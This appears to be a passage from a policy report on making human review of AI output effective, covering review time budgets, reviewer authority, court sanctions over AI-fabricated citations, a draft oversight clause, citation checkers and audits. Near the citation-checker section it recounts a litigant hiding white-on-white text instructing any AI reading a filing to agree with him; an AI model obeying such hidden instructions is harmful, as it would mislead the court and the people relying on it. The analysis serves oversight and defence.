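A minimum number of minutes per case is the easiest rule to enforce, because software can record how long a file was open. A one-minute minimum would have exposed Cigna's refusals immediately. But a reviewer can open a file and walk away, and the experiments with forced delays suggest that even people who stay at the screen may not search any better. One minimum also can't suit both a two-minute lookup and a three-hour medical file. A minimum is most useful as a low threshold for finding reviews that were too short to have been genuine.

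Caseload limits deal with the cause more directly. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, a reviewer who does nothing else for seven hours a day can complete 28. A limit gives reviewers no reason to let time pass without checking anything, and an inspector can compare the limit with the number of decisions each person approved. But the limit has to allow for reviewers' other work. It also has to vary with difficulty, or managers could give one reviewer all the hard files and still comply.

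A right to delay would let a reviewer hold back an output until they had checked it, but reviewers may not ask for the time. An extension was available to the Kansas lawyers, and none of them requested one. It would help to make delay the default, so that a decision took effect only after the reviewer had recorded the check. Someone would still bear the burden of waiting. An insurer could keep paying a patient's bills during the check, but a person applying for emergency housing might be on the street.

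Goldin's 48-hour arrangement is a modest version of this idea. It reserves time for checking by shortening the time for drafting. In the Pennsylvania case, it would have left Anderson's firm only Friday and the weekend to write the motion. The firm might have hated that, but it could have started earlier or asked for more time.

The most promising option is a duty to budget time for checking. Before using a system, an organisation would estimate the number of outputs and how long a proper check takes, preferably from a trial with its own reviewers. It would then show that it had enough staff hours, and repeat the calculation if the volume grew. For example, an agency that expects 2,000 recommendations a month, each taking 15 minutes to check, needs 500 staff hours a month. If it has two reviewers with 140 hours each, it is 220 hours short, and an inspector can see this before anyone receives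 a wrong decision.

An organisation could not work out this budget from a tool's advertised accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, that would mean 960 more reviews for the first system, or 240 hours at 15 minutes each.

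An organisation might also choose a conveniently low estimate, such as two minutes for a check that takes fifteen. A regulator could test the estimate by timing a few experienced reviewers on a sample of real cases and recording how many errors they caught. If the reviewers needed fifteen minutes per case, the organisation would have to hire more reviewers, use the system for fewer decisions, or justify checking only some of the decisions.

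## Authority to reject AI output

Reviewers need authority as well as training and time. If they lack it, an agency could still send out decisions that they wanted to stop. This authority has three parts. Formal power means that the rules let reviewers reject an output. Practical freedom means that they can do so without being penalised. Control over release means that only the version they approved can leave the organisation.

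Suppose a benefits officer can approve the software's recommendation with one click but has to write a twenty-minute memo to reject it. The officer's target is 28 cases a day, which leaves 15 minutes for each. If three recommendations are wrong, the memos take an hour and the officer finishes only 24 cases. The officer has the formal power to reject recommendations, but using it makes them look slow compared with a colleague who approves everything and meets the target. If the system posts refusal letters overnight, before the officer has opened the files, a rejection the next morning comes too late to stop them.

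### Responsibility without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the moral and legal blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The indicator light in the control room depended on the signal sent to the valve, not on the valve's position, so the operators believed the valve had closed. They made serious mistakes and received much of the blame, but they were relying on a misleading instrument that other people had designed. Elish argues that control over such systems is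 spread across many people and machines, but that in both law and public opinion, people still look for one person who was in charge.

An oversight mandate can create a moral crumple zone if it makes a reviewer responsible for errors but leaves the employer free to set the targets, the software's permissions and the consequences of rejecting AI output.

Most of the lawyers who filed fake citations had the authority to reject AI output. Schwartz and Reeves, for example, were free to delete any case that ChatGPT gave them. Local counsel who receives another firm's brief on the day it is due is less free to reject it, because the client may lose the case if counsel refuses to sign.

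Holding a reviewer responsible even when their position is weak can also be useful, because it gives them a reason to demand better terms. Goldin got his 48-hour rule this way. But he was a lawyer who could turn work down, and a benefits officer on a temporary contract probably can't bargain like that.

### Four steps in Arizona

Maren Bam owned a law firm that represented people claiming disability benefits. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona examined how a brief with her signature came to contain so many false citations, and Bam described a four-step process:

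1. Bam screened the case for merit.
2. A paralegal assigned the brief to a lawyer who would write it.
3. A supervising lawyer reviewed the draft and spot-checked its citations.
4. Bam reviewed and edited it, "relying in good faith" on the writer and the internal review.

Only the last two steps involved reviewing the draft, and neither required anyone to check every citation. The brief cited authorities 19 times. Three of the cases did not exist, and the brief attributed them to three real judges of the same court. Many of the other citations misquoted real decisions or relied on them for statements they did not contain. By the court's count, only five to seven of the 19 citations were to real authorities that either matched the quotation or generally supported the point.

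Even a small spot-check should have exposed this. Suppose the supervising lawyer had picked four of the 19 citations at random. If she had checked only that the cases existed, she would have had about a 47% chance of missing all three fake ones. If she had also compared each case with the brief, the chance of picking four sound citations would have been under 1%, even if seven of the 19 were sound. The court concluded that she had evidently not followed the firm's process.

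The supervising lawyer found other faults. She emailed Bam that the arguments were "great" but that part of the medical analysis was improper and another part underdeveloped. It was her birthday weekend, and she planned to finish editing on the next business day. Bam replied that they were "not on the same page" and that the brief was late. The supervising lawyer then mentioned health problems and assured Bam that she understood what Bam expected. The two discussed the brief and filed it.

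The supervising lawyer's employer was pressing her to finish and would also give the final approval. The exchange shows how someone can keep the formal power to hold back a document while losing some of the practical freedom to use it. Nothing in the exchange suggests that she suspected the citations or wanted to stop the filing.

Bam had every kind of authority, since she owned the firm and signed the brief. The firm had sent the brief's writer another court's warning about invented cases, and the writer had acknowledged receiving it. Bam told the court she had not known about the false citations, but the court answered that a signer can't delegate the duty to inquire. It removed her from the case, struck the brief, and ordered her to write to the three judges and send its ruling to every judge in her other cases.

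Bam said her firm would now require research logs from writers and require supervisors to check every citation. This is an improvement because it changes what a reviewer does instead of adding another reviewer.

### What extra reviewers add

Organisations often respond to a failed review by adding another one. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers work independently.

Suppose each of four reviewers misses 20% of errors. If they all check everything and their misses are independent, the chance that all four miss an error is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the last three trust the first without checking, 20% of errors survive, the same as with one reviewer.

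Most reviews are probably somewhere in between. If each later reviewer has a chance *c* of checking a particular item instead of trusting the previous approval, that reviewer misses an error with probability 1 − 0.8*c*. The share of errors that survives all four reviews is therefore 0.2 × (1 − 0.8*c*)³.

| How often each later reviewer really checks | Errors that survive, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
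| Always | About 2 |
| Half the time | 43 |
| A quarter of the time | 102 |
| Never | 200 |

Even reviewers who always check may all miss the same kind of error. Suppose all four are proofreaders who can look up a case but can't tell whether it supports the argument, and 100 of the 1,000 errors are of that kind. Each proofreader still misses those 100 and a ninth of the other 900, or 200 in total. After all four check, about 100 errors remain, and a fifth proofreader would remove almost none of them. Replacing one of the four with a lawyer who catches 80% of both kinds would leave about 20.

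Extra reviewers can also make each other less careful. If all four expect the others to catch mistakes, and each misses 60% of errors as a result, about 13% of errors get through. One careful reviewer who misses 10% would do better. That reviewer would also find it harder to blame someone else, whereas Bam could point to a supervisor and a writer.

### Drafts that skipped the review

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a document that is filed without review. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal dealt with a petition full of false citations, including a nonexistent decision attributed to the court itself. The lawyer, Barry Leff, said he normally had AI do the research and write a first draft, then verified every citation and revised the draft. He said he had done so here and removed the false citations, but had made his final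 edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's original draft.

The court did not decide whether this was true, but said it would not excuse the filing even if it were. Leff also supplied the version he said he had meant to file. It still argued that the court could hear the case and did not mention decisions going back to at least 1979 that said it could not. The court considered this a failure of competence and referred Leff to the Florida Bar. Checking every citation in a draft, as Leff said he had done, does not reveal cases the draft leaves out.

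If Leff's account is accurate, he had the power to reject the AI's errors and used it, but he lacked control over which draft was filed. He promised to confirm in future that he was filing the correct one, which is sensible but relies on the same person remembering an extra step at the end of the job.

Federal judges have about as much authority to reject a draft as anyone can have, since they hold office for life and no one can penalise them for sending it back to a clerk. Yet in 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, had to withdraw orders containing AI errors after lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors.

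Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, despite a ban on generative AI that Neals had communicated only orally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary order in a challenge to a state law on diversity programmes. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Neals's order contained fake quotations, some of them attributed to the defendants, and Wingate's order named people who were not parties and referred to sworn statements by people who did not appear in the case.

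Both judges said that their drafts normally went through several levels of review, but that an early draft had reached the docket, the court's public record, without that review. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight". He had earlier described the errors as "clerical", and now explained that he meant his chambers had failed to confirm some information, not that the legal reasoning was wrong.

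Neither letter explains who put the draft on the docket or whether the judge had read it first, and the right remedy depends on the answer. If staff could issue an order in the judge's name without final approval, the judge did not control its release. If the judge approved the draft without reading it carefully, the failure was much like LoDuca's.

Neals put the ban in writing and said he had strengthened the review of opinions. Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff print the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft. The printing rule resembles Ryan Walter's proposal that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. But neither judge described anything that would physically stop an unreviewed draft from reaching the docket again.

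Adding a fifth reviewer hardly helps when some documents skip review. Suppose four independent reviewers each miss 20% of errors, so together they let through 0.16%, but 2% of documents are never reviewed. If errors are spread evenly across the documents, about 2.16% of them get out. A fifth reviewer with the same miss rate reduces this to about 2.03%, while stopping the unreviewed documents reduces it to 0.16%.

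The federal judiciary's national response has mainly been advice. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it had set up an AI task force earlier that year and issued interim guidance on 31 July, shortly after the two orders but before the Senate inquiry. The guidance recommends independently verifying all AI output, states that people who use AI or approve its use are accountable for the work, and warns against delegating judicial decisions to AI.

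Grassley wanted formal rules, and noted that both cases had well-funded parties who could challenge the errors. He feared that a poor or self-represented litigant might never have exposed them. His concern is fair, because in each case a lawyer outside the judge's chambers caught errors that the judge's own staff had missed.

In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas says each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. Rodriguez also helped conduct a survey of federal judges, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). One in three respondents permitted AI use in their chambers and one in four had no official policy, but only 112 of the 502 judges surveyed replied.

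In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit set aside a preliminary injunction Wingate had issued in the same Mississippi case and ordered the case reassigned (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

### A firm and its supervisor

Most of the sanctions described so far were against individuals. In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (2026), Judge Linda Kevins of the state trial court in Suffolk County, New York, also penalised the firm and a supervisor who had not written the document.

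The case concerned a house that collapsed during construction. Maria-Eleni Kiousenterlis, who had been admitted to the bar about a year earlier, filed the architect's opposition to a motion. It cited two nonexistent cases, contained a false quotation, and misused two real decisions. She had copied much of it from a brief in an unrelated lawsuit, where another judge had already criticised the citations to the nonexistent cases. Kiousenterlis denied using AI and said she had found the brief on Westlaw. Kevins was not convinced, but held that the filing was sanctionable either way.

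Her supervisor, Thomas Fleming, said nothing at his level of review had suggested a problem. The firm had recently acquired a version of Westlaw with AI features, and Fleming admitted he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff". Kevins found that Fleming could not adequately supervise an associate's use of a tool he did not understand. Fleming had the formal power to reject the document, but he lacked the knowledge to use that power well.

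After the other side complained, Fleming and another senior lawyer did use their authority to revise Kiousenterlis's letter to the court. The letter apologised for "citation inaccuracies" and asked for a chance to redo the filing, but did not admit that some of the cited cases did not exist. Kevins treated this as a separate failure of supervision.

New York's professional rules require firms to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their lawyers follow the rules, and require supervisors to oversee work adequately. Kevins applied those duties to Fleming and the firm. The firm's handbook covered AI but not copying from someone else's AI-written brief, and Fleming conceded that this might be a gap. Kevins fined the two lawyers $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the other side's legal costs.

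The firm therefore paid 80% of the total, which seems reasonable because it chose the research tool, wrote the handbook and decided who would supervise a new lawyer. Kiousenterlis was still responsible for reading the cases she cited, and her inexperience did not stop her from doing so.

### What a rule could require

Practical freedom to reject an output is the hardest thing to secure, because employers rarely admit to punishing someone for it. Article 38 of the EU's GDPR is a useful model. It bars an organisation from dismissing or penalising its data protection officer for performing the officer's tasks. An oversight rule could give the same protection to reviewers who reject an output in good faith and record a short reason.

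Courts have sometimes provided this protection themselves. In *Wieder v. Skala* (1992), New York's highest court let a lawyer sue his former firm for breach of contract after he alleged that it had fired him for insisting that it report a colleague's misconduct. But a right to sue helps only after the firing, and it does nothing about the benefits officer's twenty-minute memos. A rule could address that burden directly by requiring employers to count a rejected output as completed work and to adjust targets for the time rejections take. It might also require a short reason for approvals, so that approving is no longer the only easy choice.

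This protection should not cover a reviewer who rejects everything to avoid blame. An employer should be able to retrain or move that reviewer, provided it can show that the rejections were wrong, not just frequent.

Control over release is easier to write into a rule. An organisation could name a person who must approve an output before it takes effect, along with a deputy for absences. Naming someone matters less than giving them the power to block release. If the software can send a refusal letter without the named person's approval, the rule has created a moral crumple zone, in which that person takes the blame for a decision they didn't control. Preferably, the named person should not have a deadline that depends on release, as Bam did.

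Hopkins would tie approval to a specific version of a document, so that nobody can change it unnoticed afterward. Software can do this by calculating a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the approved file. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code, and the system can refuse to send any file whose code doesn't match. If Leff had approved his corrected draft in such a system, he could not have filed the AI's version by mistake. Fixing a late typing error would require a new approval, but that is a minor inconvenience for a court filing or a benefits refusal.

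The approval should also be stored outside the document, because a signature on the page is weak evidence of approval if software can reproduce it. Hopkins describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, a case in which AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had neither transcribed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers found this out by obtaining an independent transcript and contacting her.

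For the most serious decisions, a rule could require two separate checks, as the AI Act does for biometric matches. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's conclusion, and the output should stay on hold if they disagree. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%, although the second check roughly doubles the staff time.

Separate checks also let an organisation estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose each reviewer finds 40 errors, and 32 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 32 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, or 80%. If the second reviewer catches the same share of all errors, the 40 they found are about 80% of the total, which is therefore about 50. Together the reviewers found 48, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and it is worthless if one copied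 from the other.

Finally, a rule could place duties on the organisation as well as the reviewer. US federal courts already have some basis for this, since Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible when one of its lawyers breaks the rule. The reviewer should still have a duty, because Reeves didn't check even though his firm had warned him. But the organisation usually has the records of targets, permissions and past rejections, so it should have to prove that the reviewer was able to stop the output. If it can't, it should bear the liability itself.

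## How to draft an oversight duty that can be tested

Many oversight rules amount to little more than "outputs shall be subject to human review". The benefits officer who approved a refusal after eight seconds arguably complied with that wording, as did LoDuca, who read his colleague's brief for flow and grammar. The wording doesn't specify who must do the review, and an inspector could confirm only that some human was involved.

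Suppose a legislator rewrites it for a benefits agency whose software recommends decisions and drafts the letters explaining them. The letters cite payslips, medical reports and regulations. The numbered wording below is an illustration and does not come from any existing law.

### Rewriting the clause

> 1. A reviewer must check each output before it takes effect. The agency may appoint only reviewers who have passed a test on the same kind of output within the past year.

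This test would exclude a supervisor like Fleming, who didn't understand the tool his associate might have used. It would not have stopped Reeves, who knew that AI invents cases but didn't check. The agency would have to build the test from old files with known answers and rebuild it whenever the software changed substantially.

> 2. The reviewer must check each fact and source the output depends on against the original, and must obtain the original without using the system that produced the output.

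This addition would probably have prevented more of the known citation failures than any other, since most of the signers never opened the sources. It also rules out Schwartz's method of asking ChatGPT whether its own case was real. The word "compare" extends the duty to real sources that the output misdescribes. Comparing is slow, because reading the sources for the 30-citation brief took far longer than looking them up. The words "on which the output depends" reduce the work a little, though people will argue about what they cover.

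A schedule could list acceptable originals, much as Ontario's rules list the publishers whose decisions are presumed authentic. Contrary evidence can rebut that presumption, as the Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to the Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024) explains.

> 3. The agency must not give reviewers more outputs than they can check in the time that a trial has shown to be necessary.

Cigna's 1.2-second reviews would fail this test. To pass it, the agency that was 220 hours a month short would have to hire people or use the software less. Reviewers who are told to check everything still need enough time to do it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every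 answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

> 4. No output may take effect until the reviewer approves it. The agency must count a rejection as completed work and must not penalise a reviewer for rejecting an output in good faith.

This would stop refusal letters from going out overnight, and a similar rule might have kept the two federal judges' faulty orders off the docket. Much of the burden would fall on claimants, because correct awards would also arrive later. The agency could release awards at once and hold only refusals, but then it would sometimes have to ask people to repay money they had already spent.

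> 5. An approval covers only the version that the reviewer checked, and the agency's software must block the release of any other version.

If Leff's account is true, this would have kept the AI's uncorrected draft out of court. It adds little work once the software is in place, apart from a new approval for each late correction.

> 6. The agency must record who checked the output, which originals they opened, how long they took, and what they decided and why. It must keep the record for three years.

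Uber lost its case over three drivers because it could describe its review process but could not show what the reviewers had contributed. If recording each review takes a minute, 2,000 outputs a month will require about 33 hours of typing. The recorded review times also let managers monitor staff closely, so the agency should restrict who sees them. Otherwise, managers could use them to reward the hasty reviews that the record is meant to prevent.

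> 7. Each quarter, an independent auditor must recheck a random sample of decisions, measure how many planted errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject, and publish the results. If the results fall below the regulator's standard, the agency must stop using the system for these decisions.

A planted misquotation might have exposed the weakness in Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review before an opponent did. Rechecking 200 files a quarter for half an hour each would take the agency 100 hours, compared with 1,500 hours of ordinary review. Without the last sentence of the draft duty, the agency could publish bad results every quarter and change nothing.

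*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists with experiments that measure whether reviewers catch faulty outputs. One sample checklist item is whether a stop button exists, which an inspector can tick quickly even if no reviewer has ever dared to press it. Experiments are more informative but require money and expertise, so the paper suggests using them when a checklist gives unclear results. The illustrative clause requires testing whatever the checklist shows, because the agency with the eight-second officer could have passed most checklists.

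### Links, copies and logs

A link is an easy way to show that someone found a source. In the National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts proposes that electronic court filings include "a functional hyperlink" for each citation to a court decision, statute or other authority. Each link would have to lead to an official source or a reputable database and work on the day of filing. Roberts reasons that a lawyer who tries to link an invented case will find nothing to link to.

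Some courts already have similar rules. New York's Commercial Division has required links to documents on its own docket since 2020, and its judges may require links to legal authorities too. The Ontario Courts' *Consolidated Provincial Practice Direction for Criminal Proceedings* requires written arguments to link to authorities on a free public site, such as CanLII, when they are available there.

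In Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*, Tyler Maulsby, who represented Schwartz, is sceptical of mandatory hyperlinks. He warns that AI can invent a web address as well as a case, and that lawyers don't check the links that leading legal AI tools already add. Court software could catch invented addresses by following each link and comparing the case name on the page with the citation, but it could not tell whether the lawyer had read the page. Daniel Ho of Stanford adds that many links lead to expensive databases, which other people may be unable to open. Ontario's preference for free sites largely avoids that problem, but it depends on having a free collection as good as CanLII.

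Roberts's rule would solve only part of the problem because it would exempt people without lawyers, as eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) points out. People without lawyers accounted for about 59% of the American entries in Vaquill's count. Instead of exempting them, a court could ask them to link to a free site or mark any case they couldn't find there. That would take them little effort and would show the clerk which citations to look up.

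Ryan Walter, writing in the National Law Review, proposes a stricter rule that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* (2026) notes that the federal appeals courts already require copies of some unpublished cases, and suggests extending the requirement to trial courts. That extension might have stopped Quesada, who cited his fake cases as unpublished.

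Schwartz and LoDuca gave the court copies of the cases they cited, but ChatGPT had written those copies. Software that only matched citations to attached files would have accepted all of them. A copy is good evidence only if the court can confirm that it came from a named database, so a working link is more useful than a copy.

No one seems to have measured whether links or copies reduce fake citations. Ontario's experience shows that such rules also need enforcing. The law firm Pallett Valo describes a written argument, partly generated by AI, that lacked both the required links and the certificate of authenticity. The lawyer had confirmed that the cases existed but had not read them. In *Factum containing fake case law likely generated by AI submitted in Ontario*, another firm, Gardiner Roberts, reads the certificate as requiring lawyers at least to check that the links lead to real cases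 and that those cases support the argument. Filing software could have rejected the written argument for its missing links, but only a person, or much better software, could have found that the cases didn't support it.

Logs can show more than links, such as whether a reviewer opened the payslips and for how long, but they can't show that the reviewer understood them. They are more informative when an auditor also knows the system's error rate. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer approves 200 in a row, the chance that all 200 were correct is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so the reviewer has almost certainly missed an error. Comparing approvals with the error rate is a better test than a rejection quota, which reviewers could meet by rejecting outputs at random.

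### Planted errors

Because links and logs only record what reviewers did, an auditor would plant errors to measure whether the review worked. Hopkins wants public bodies to know whether reviewers can catch realistic failures "under the conditions in which they work". The auditor would put altered files in the ordinary queue so that reviewers see them when they are tired and behind schedule.

A test with too few planted errors can't reliably tell good reviewers from weak ones. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average would still pass about one time in six, and one who catches 80% would fail about one time in three. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 40, the weaker reviewer would pass less than 1% of the time. Few reviewers will see 50 planted errors in a quarter, so a regulator should usually judge the agency on its whole team's results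 and use individual scores to decide who needs help.

The test files should be copies of old cases, and the software must stop them from being sent, because refusing a real person's benefits as part of a test would be indefensible. The planted errors should also vary, because reviewers who learn that the auditor always changes a date will start looking only at dates. The best evidence that planting errors improves detection comes from the experiment in which students searched for letters. Nobody seems to have tested the method on lawyers or benefits officers for long enough to find out whether the improvement lasts.

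### Automated citation checkers

Software that looks up references could take over some of the routine work. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 academic references that they had verified by hand. Of these references, 33 had problems, ranging from wrong titles and authors to sources that nobody could find.

| Checker | Problem references caught, of 33 | Genuine references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
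|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Suppose a report has 100 references, five of them bad. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would flag nearly all five and about 48 genuine ones, so a reviewer would look up about 53 references instead of 100. HalluCiteChecker would flag only about 30, but would probably miss two of the bad references. These rates are rough because the test covered three documents, one of which contained 26 of the 33 problems.

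A checker's reported success can also be misleading. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested a tool only on fabricated citations, so it reports no false-alarm rate. A program that flagged every citation would get a perfect score on that test. The tool relied mostly on mismatched authors and missed fabrications that resembled a real paper.

Tools that check legal citations have further weaknesses. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that leading models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the GPT-5 system wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine citations missing from the free database, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about two thirds. The GPT-5 system also ran out of its allotted steps on almost 30% of the excerpts, which typically contained two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000.

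People can also try to manipulate a checker. Hopkins describes a Connecticut case, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a litigant hid white text on a white background telling any AI that read the filing to agree with him. The text had no effect because the court wasn't using AI to decide the matter. But a court that used AI to screen filings should show its staff all the text the software reads.

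*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends sending references that fail an automated check to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. This seems right while false alarms are so common. Passing the automated check should not count as full verification, because the same paper warns that current tools are unreliable when a real source is cited for a false claim.

Even so, a late check can find errors that experts have missed. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026, a leading language technology conference, found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 papers that the conference had already accepted.

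### Green's critique

The clause above assumes that people can review AI output well if the rule is written properly. Green (2022) doubts this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 documents from around the world. They are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input.

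Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion doesn't help much if people are bad at telling which outputs are wrong. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations meant to make human input meaningful can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

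Even a conscientious reviewer can make decisions worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer corrects 60 of them but also overturns 8% of the 900 correct ones, which is 72. That leaves 40 of the original errors and adds 72 new ones, for a total of 112 wrong decisions instead of 100. Item 7 therefore measures wrongful rejections too.

Green cites some contrary evidence, an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Much of the research also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which reviewers can't look up at the time as they can a citation or a payslip. Green's pessimism is therefore less convincing when reviewers check something against an independent source than when they make a judgment, where the trials with doctors tend to support it.

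The other half of the critique is that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness.

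Oversight can also direct blame at the wrong people. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer were disciplined, but Green argues that the leaders who chose the system and the companies that sold it were more responsible.

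Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify that use in writing. Some uses would be forbidden. For the rest, the agency would consider how much human discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests. If people and the algorithm would work together, the agency would need evidence that the combination improves decisions, from experiments first with members of the public and then with practitioners.

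The agency would then publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model for local governments is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could use the American procedure for making regulations, which requires them to invite and answer public comments.

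Better wording answers some of this. Item 7 requires evidence that review works and stops the agency if it doesn't. But the evidence comes only after the system has begun affecting people, so the clause needs one more item:

> 8. Before first using the system, the agency must publish a trial that compares reviewers' decisions with and without it. The agency may use the system only if it improves the decisions and an elected body approves.

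This could delay a useful system by months, and elected members may approve whatever officials put in front of them. But it would at least make the people who chose the system answer for that choice. It also does more than reword the oversight duty, since the clause now includes much of Green's alternative. Even a well-drafted duty on reviewers can't settle whether a city should use facial recognition on its residents at all.

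### Measuring harm instead of activity

In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or rely on it well enough that person and system together outperform either alone.

How severe the errors are can change which reviewer looks better. Suppose 50 of an agency's letters contain errors. In 45, the phone number is wrong, which costs each claimant about €5 in wasted time. The other five wrongly refuse a claim, at a cost of €2,000 each. The total harm is €10,225. A reviewer who corrects every phone number but misses every refusal catches 90% of the errors and prevents only 2% of the harm. A reviewer who catches only four of the refusals catches 8% of the errors but prevents 78% of the harm. The auditor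 in item 7 should give more weight to more harmful errors.

The framework also helps explain why a reviewer failed. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the reviewer had the right information, noticed it, interpreted it correctly, was able to act and had a workable way to do so. For example, an officer who never received the payslips needs different help from one who misread them.

Their template for documenting oversight covers the task, the people, the technology and the organisation. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it showed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This is good evidence that the template can expose confusion on paper, but it does not show that using the template reduces harm.

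Harm is also hard for an inspector to measure, because nobody sees what would have happened without the review. Gaube and colleagues accept that compliance criteria are difficult to apply. For most agencies, a weighted error rate from planted errors and random rechecks is probably the closest they will get to measuring harm.

### Whether the detail is worth it

Some organisations will treat an eight-item clause as a box-ticking exercise, particularly item 6, since a reviewer can open a payslip without reading it. Audit results are harder to fake, though an agency might train reviewers to spot the kinds of error the auditor usually plants. Random rechecks of real decisions would reveal this, because the errors in those decisions come from the system rather than the auditor.

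The burden on small firms is a more serious problem. Maulsby told Law360 that rules requiring specific behaviour become very burdensome for people with fewer resources. A quarterly independent audit would be absurd for a lawyer practising alone, who could reasonably follow items 2 and 5 and leave the audit to organisations that make thousands of decisions. But vague rules burden small businesses too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that firms without a compliance department may struggle to know whether they are complying, and that almost any arrangement could count as compliant if there are no concrete standards.

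People without lawyers need more help than a shorter clause. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising penalties without improving access to case law, these litigants may give up using AI while professionals continue to benefit from it. They recommend practical guidance on checking citations and free access to all case law. Courts should make sure self-represented people can get the original sources before expecting them to check every citation against them.

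Detailed rules also go out of date. A newer version of ChatGPT invented citations more often than an older one, so a caseload limit set for the older version would have been wrong for the newer one. This is a good reason to leave numbers out of the statute. The illustrative clause instead refers to a trial and a regulator's standard, which can both change without new legislation.

Finally, the checks may cost more than the errors. If a reviewer's time costs €30 an hour, a 15-minute check costs €7.50. If 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the agency pays about €188 for each error caught. If only 1% are wrong and the reviewer catches 60%, it pays €1,250. That seems reasonable for preventing a wrongful refusal that costs €2,000, but not for correcting a phone number. Including correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects would raise the cost further.

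### When to forbid or automate a step

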